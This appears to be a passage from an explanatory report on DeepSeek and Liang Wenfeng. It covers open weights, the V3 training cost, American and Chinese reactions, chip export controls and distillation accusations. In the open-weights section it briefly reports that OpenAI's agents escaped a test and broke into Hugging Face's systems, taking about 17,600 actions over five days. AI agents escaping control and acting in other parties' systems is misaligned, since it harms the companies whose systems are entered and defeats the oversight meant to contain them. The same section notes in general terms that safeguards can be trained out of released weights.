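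The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their models. For its December 2025 AI Safety Index, eight outside experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities and protects whistleblowers. DeepSeek got a D, up from an F that July. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people. DeepSeek's grade was low partly because the index rewards publishing policies and DeepSeek had published very few. The institute gave these grades a year before DeepSeek published its risk policy.

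### Open weights when models become very capable

The main argument against releasing the weights of a very capable model is that nobody can take them back. If DeepSeek discovers a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers, it can change the model, block a user or turn the service off. It can't do any of this when someone runs a copy on their own computer. Safeguards are also easier to remove from a copy. A model refuses harmful requests because training has adjusted its weights to make refusal likely, and someone who has the weights can undo this with further training.

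The opposing argument is that closed models concentrate power. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made this argument to the Security Council in terms close to Liang's. According to Xinhua, he said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers could have more of it than defenders, and a few companies or countries more than everyone else. He argued that open-source tools would help spread capabilities and control. His company's business depends on open models, but he also had direct experience of a closed one going wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they took about 17,600 actions over five days, by the company's count in Stanciuc. Keeping the weights private had not prevented this, but it meant OpenAI could shut the agents down, which would be much harder if thousands of strangers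 were running them.

Openness also lets outsiders inspect a model. For the American government's tests, the Center could download DeepSeek's models and attack them on its own machines without asking permission. Researchers can also study the inside of an open model in ways that an API does not allow. But inspection is limited because DeepSeek keeps its training data private, and anyone who finds a serious fault after release cannot correct the copies already in use.

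Liang's reasons for openness address only part of this. Bengio warned the Security Council of three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Liang's argument against monopoly bears on concentration of power, and his case there is fair. The ecosystem he wants also helps outside researchers, although he has never given safety research as a reason for it. He has said nothing about misuse or about the fact that a release is permanent. He told investors that he was not afraid of others running DeepSeek's models, and the one worry he added was that they might get some detail wrong and end up with worse results or higher costs.

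He also argued that few companies can run the models as cheaply as DeepSeek. This protects DeepSeek against competitors, which have to serve millions of requests at a profit, but it doesn't prevent misuse. A criminal group or a hostile state needs only one working copy and doesn't have to run it efficiently.

His own forecasts make the objection stronger. If a model could keep learning after release, pre-release tests would reveal less about how it later behaves. And if it could build its successor, anyone with the weights and enough chips could start that process, including people who would skip the safety work. ChinaTalk thinks Liang implicitly assumes that AGI itself will be open. He has never explained in public why that would be safe. DeepSeek does at least acknowledge the problem in its new policy.

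### Why he may have said so little

The simplest explanation is that nobody asked him. Yu Lili's questions in both interviews were about money, chips, hiring and competition, and the investors mostly asked about the same things. That explains much of his silence, but Liang had chances to raise the subject himself. In 2024 Waves asked him what the end game for large models would be, and he described an industry of specialised suppliers. In 2026 he began the meeting with a long talk about DeepSeek's vision, and he chose which of the written questions to answer.

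His audience in 2026 may also have mattered, because he was speaking to people about to invest billions of yuan. Investors want to hear about returns, and a founder has little to gain by telling them that his product might be catastrophic. Yet Liang told them several other things that investors seldom like to hear, such as that making products was not his priority. He also seems to have spoken fairly freely. According to ChinaTalk, he said that DeepSeek could acquire "noncompliant" chips, a far riskier admission than a few sentences about safety. The investors' presence also doesn't explain the interviews, which he gave to a journalist.

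Another possibility is that Liang leaves the subject to the state. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have made companies that offer generative AI to the public responsible for what it produces, and many must first pass a security assessment. The rules mainly cover content, including political content, and do little about an AI that escapes control. The government's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework is broader. It has listed loss of control as a risk since 2024, and Zhang reports that the authorities updated its classification of risks in September 2026. So a Chinese founder can raise the subject without defying the government, as Chen had already shown. No direct evidence supports this explanation, because Liang has not mentioned regulation either.

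He may think the danger is far away, though some of his statements suggest otherwise. He gives no date for continual learning, expects change to be gradual, and says DeepSeek lacks the chips to train models as large as the biggest American ones. Someone who believes this could reasonably conclude that there is time, or that the leading labs will meet the problems first. But in 2024 he thought AGI might be only two years away, and in 2026 he said that AI was already helping DeepSeek build AI and that this would speed up progress.

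The remaining explanation is that he does not share the concern, or does not share it strongly. ChinaTalk suggests that he may be less worried than others about the consequences of a race, and that he may see the pursuit of AGI as worthy in itself. This explanation fits what he has said best. He told investors that DeepSeek began with great goodwill towards the world and a belief that its work would be useful to humanity. He seems to assume that something useful will turn out well if it is made with good intentions and shared widely.

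DeepSeek's recent conduct is the best evidence against this reading. Liang owns about two-thirds of the company, so he could presumably have blocked the December policy, which restricts the openness he values most. However, he told investors that he does not decide everything himself and pushes a plan only when his staff already agree. The policy may therefore reflect the views of colleagues such as Chen more than his own.

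## How did outsiders respond after DeepSeek-V3 and R1?

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. AI researchers noticed V3, but most people outside China first heard of the company in the last week of January, when its free chatbot app reached the top of Apple's App Store in the United States. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent, which took almost 600 billion dollars off its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

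Investors were reacting mostly to DeepSeek's estimate, published a month earlier, that training V3 cost about 5.6 million dollars. American companies were planning to spend billions on data centres. If a good model needed so few chips, Nvidia might sell fewer of them.

### What the 5.6 million dollars covers

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran to train the final version of V3 and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

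| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at 2 dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training used 2,048 chips for just under two months. Much of the saving came from the design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but take less memory and time to process.

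DeepSeek said in the same paper that the total excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes salaries, data and any chips used for other work. Including R1, which came later, would add little to the total. In its September 2025 Nature paper, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

The figure is believable as the price of one training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that the run needed about 2.5 million chip-hours, using standard formulas that predict the computing a model needs from its size and the amount of training text. That is close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million, although the estimate relies on DeepSeek's own statement of how much text it used.

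Bank of America called DeepSeek's training cost figure "misleading" because it omits research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek had disclosed the main omission itself. The mistake was to compare the cost of one training run with another company's whole budget. Other models' costs also look low when calculated the same way. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives $2.75 million for a 32-billion-parameter version at the same hourly rate, though its preferred measure is how long training took.

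In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. He wrote that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions, on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the leading American models, which he counted as another factor of two, so it would have been normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as those models had a year earlier. If Sonnet cost $40 million, for example, an eighth would be $5 million, slightly less than DeepSeek reported for V3. Amodei thought it more significant that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

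Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had an interest in playing down a rival, and he did not publish Claude 3.5 Sonnet's exact training cost. But he accepted DeepSeek's cost figure and praised V3's engineering. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling, because companies that learn to train more cheaply spend the savings on better models. He was right about Nvidia. Its shares recovered within months, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion.

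### Rivals and the case for openness

On 31 January, during a public question session on Reddit, someone asked Sam Altman about releasing OpenAI's weights. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes his reply: "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here." Altman added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the issue was not the company's top priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he also called DeepSeek's model very good and predicted that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than before.

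OpenAI was more critical in a policy submission to the government that March, calling DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". At the time, High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only known source of money.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. DeepSeek was only one of the reasons. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models, and that OpenAI's shrinking lead made a completely closed approach harder to justify. OpenAI kept its best models closed and released less information than DeepSeek had. The table of training costs in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million chip-hours for the larger gpt-oss model but no figure for the amount of training text.

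Meta, which already published the weights of its Llama models, had seemed to gain most from the argument for openness. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that DeepSeek had strengthened his conviction about open source, and that he wanted the world's open standard to be American. In July he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without its weights, but said it hoped to open later versions.

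Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known argument that R1 was a win for openness. He said it showed open models overtaking closed ones, rather than China overtaking America. DeepSeek had built on tools and models that Meta had given away, he said, and now everyone could build on DeepSeek's work. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 a gift to the world. *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (Goldman, 2025) presented R1 as a turning point for the whole industry.

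LeCun was right about how research spreads, but "overtaking" was an overstatement, because R1 roughly matched o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier.

### Washington's two answers

Andreessen also called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and others took up the phrase. On the day Nvidia fell, President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry but said cheaper AI would be good. His officials were more hostile. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models, and Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that it had got around the chip controls. Other governments worried more about users' data. Italy's privacy regulator moved to block the app within days, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices.

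Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sought to compete on openness, calling for "leading open models founded on American values." It said such models have geostrategic value because businesses and researchers around the world may adopt them as standards. It left each company free to decide whether to publish its weights. The plan also ordered the government to study Chinese models. NIST, the standards agency that houses the government's AI testers, says that instruction led to the 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models.

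The other American response was to restrict chip exports. In his essay, Amodei argued that R1 made export controls more important. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. If China could get them, it would match the United States and might put more of the technology to military use. Otherwise, America and its allies might gain a lasting lead, since AI can help build better AI. He wrote that DeepSeek had not disproved this. It reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth around a billion dollars, and a country might hide purchases on that scale but not ones a hundred times larger.

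Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that Chinese engineers were learning to use chips more efficiently because chips were scarce, and that this might be speeding up China's progress. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for smarter controls.

Liang's own account supports Amodei more than Brookings. He named the chip ban as his main problem in 2024. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement, and it doubled again because their models learned less from the same data. DeepSeek was working to close those gaps, but Liang did not regard the chip shortage as a help.

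The American government did not follow Amodei's advice consistently. It restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and lifted the restriction that summer. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

### A hero at home

On the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang spoke at a symposium in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on his annual report. State television showed him there. In February he attended Xi Jinping's meeting with leading private entrepreneurs. Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote that DeepSeek might be an achievement significant enough to affect the nation's destiny.

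Much of the pride came from the fact that a team trained in China had built the models. Liang had argued in 2024 that China should become "a contributor instead of freeriding", after three decades in which its technology companies had mostly applied inventions made elsewhere. He said the real gap with America was between originality and imitation, and that without change China would always be a follower. R1 seemed to show that a homegrown team could close that gap.

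Chinese competitors soon copied DeepSeek's open-weight policy as well as its methods. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had insisted in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. But in February 2025 Baidu promised to open its next generation of models, and that June it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5. MiniMax and Moonshot released large open-weight models the same summer. MiniMax also advertised a low training cost, about $530,000 for the reinforcement learning stage of its M1 model.

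Liang's personal reputation grew again after the July 2026 leak. Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that the transcript went viral and that his talk of restraint appealed to a culture that values humility and long-term ambition.

### Idealist, strategist or national champion

Even some of Liang's opponents think he is sincere. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's people seemed in interviews like "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". ChinaTalk says his conviction is hard to doubt because he has put so much of his own wealth into DeepSeek. It compares him with Demis Hassabis, who sold DeepMind to Google to pay for research, lost much of his say over its direction and resigned in August 2026. Liang has so far accepted outside investment without giving up control.

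Amodei also objected that Liang's sincerity does not determine who will use his work. Whatever DeepSeek's researchers want, he wrote, the company is "beholden to an authoritarian government".

A second reading is that DeepSeek is open only because openness is good strategy for a company that is behind. Liang's complaint about chips supports this, since a developer with too few chips gains when other firms run its models on their own machines and when outsiders find faults and improve the tools. But DeepSeek has also given up things a pure strategist would keep, including the users who arrived after R1 and most of the engine that made its service cheap. Meta's change of course suggests a better test, because a company that opens its models only for advantage will close them when the advantage is gone. DeepSeek has not yet led the field by enough to be tested this way.

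Those who see DeepSeek as a national champion can cite the meetings with Li and Xi and, since 2026, the state's share of the company's funding. Liang's language has also shifted toward that role. ChinaTalk thinks he has partly accepted it, noting that he spoke to investors of a "historic mission" when describing how China would escape its dependence on foreign hardware. He pictured China as the world's token factory, lowering the price of intelligence as it had lowered the price of manufactured goods.

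But ChinaTalk also thinks Liang does not want to be openly part of "China, Inc.", and DeepSeek does not act much like a part of it. Its weights are as useful to Nvidia as to Huawei. Liang wants Chinese technology to succeed, but that does not mean he takes orders from the state. OpenAI's description of DeepSeek as "state-controlled" was unsupported in 2025, and even now most of the new state investors have no vote.

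Liang can easily have both idealistic and strategic reasons for sharing results, because he believes that sharing them will bring AGI closer. He only partly controls whether he becomes a national champion, since the Chinese government can make demands of him that he never invited, and the US government treats DeepSeek as a national rival whatever he intends.

### Did DeepSeek learn from its rivals' models?

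Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used outputs from an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning. American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025. Three months later, a committee of the House of Representatives judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had done so unlawfully to make R1. Mahmood (2026), who quoted that finding in testimony to the same committee, added that V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of distillation, since the web contains a lot of text that ChatGPT wrote. In the Nature paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's training data included many web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them on purpose.

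Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Anthropic can see its own accounts, so this is stronger evidence than a chatbot misidentifying itself. But it attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges, roughly 1 per cent, to DeepSeek. Anthropic also warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Outsiders can now check that concern against Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned.

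The American government then made the same accusation. The White House issued a warning in April (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation and called it the "critical core" of the companies' work (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was misleading because it left out the true cost of data taken through distillation.

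The agencies list the American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1 "between late 2024 and mid-2025". The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Both came out too late to have contributed to the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, but they do not say so.

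Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and distillation a common practice. *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责* (冯, 2026) quotes An Bo, a computer scientist in Singapore, as saying that the public evidence does not fit the claim that distillation was central, whether or not the companies used outputs from American models. He pointed to their work on efficient designs, lower-precision arithmetic and cheaper inference.

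An's argument is persuasive for DeepSeek. Answers from Claude or ChatGPT can teach a model how to reason through a problem, but they do not contain a new attention mechanism or code for running a model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek probably did train on some rivals' outputs, and new reports of this keep appearing. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays one from October. If the reports are true, they damage Liang's claim to be a contributor and not a free rider, even though much of his company's work is original.

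### The gap, the chips and the open models in late 2026

In January 2025 Amodei said V3 performed close to American models that were seven to ten months older. The gap had hardly changed by April 2026, when CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. V4 Pro was ahead of every other Chinese model CAISI had tested, and it was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

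How V4 Pro compared with American models depended heavily on the tests. On those that DeepSeek itself had reported, it looked about level with models two months old. On one mathematics competition it scored 96 per cent, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on a private test of translating software between programming languages it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78, and on abstract puzzles 46 to 79. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

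DeepSeek does better in a more recent comparison. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese news report on an analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, reports that V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 points on the LiveBench ranking and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The analysts put the gap at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek has clearly gained ground, but a gap in points cannot be converted into months, and the best models may differ more on hard, unpublished tasks than on a public ranking. Altman's prediction of a smaller lead has held up, as has Amodei's view that R1 had not put China level with the US.

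Chips remain the main constraint. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the big internet companies and far below the millions Amodei had been writing about. Liang told investors he was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei's chips, the subject they asked about most, but gave few specifics. DeepSeek's live service shows that Chinese chips can run its models, which is easier than training them. The controls seem to have slowed DeepSeek without stopping it, and the 2025 hope that clever engineering would make huge numbers of chips unnecessary has failed. Liang has since raised billions of dollars, partly to buy more chips.

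LeCun's prediction has proved only partly right. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and now Meta all keep their strongest models closed. DeepSeek is the main exception near the top of the rankings, and most of the other ambitious open releases also come from China. Chinese developers vary in how much they release. Alibaba still publishes smaller Qwen models, one of which Willison was running on his laptop in November 2026, but has sold some of its largest, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a service.
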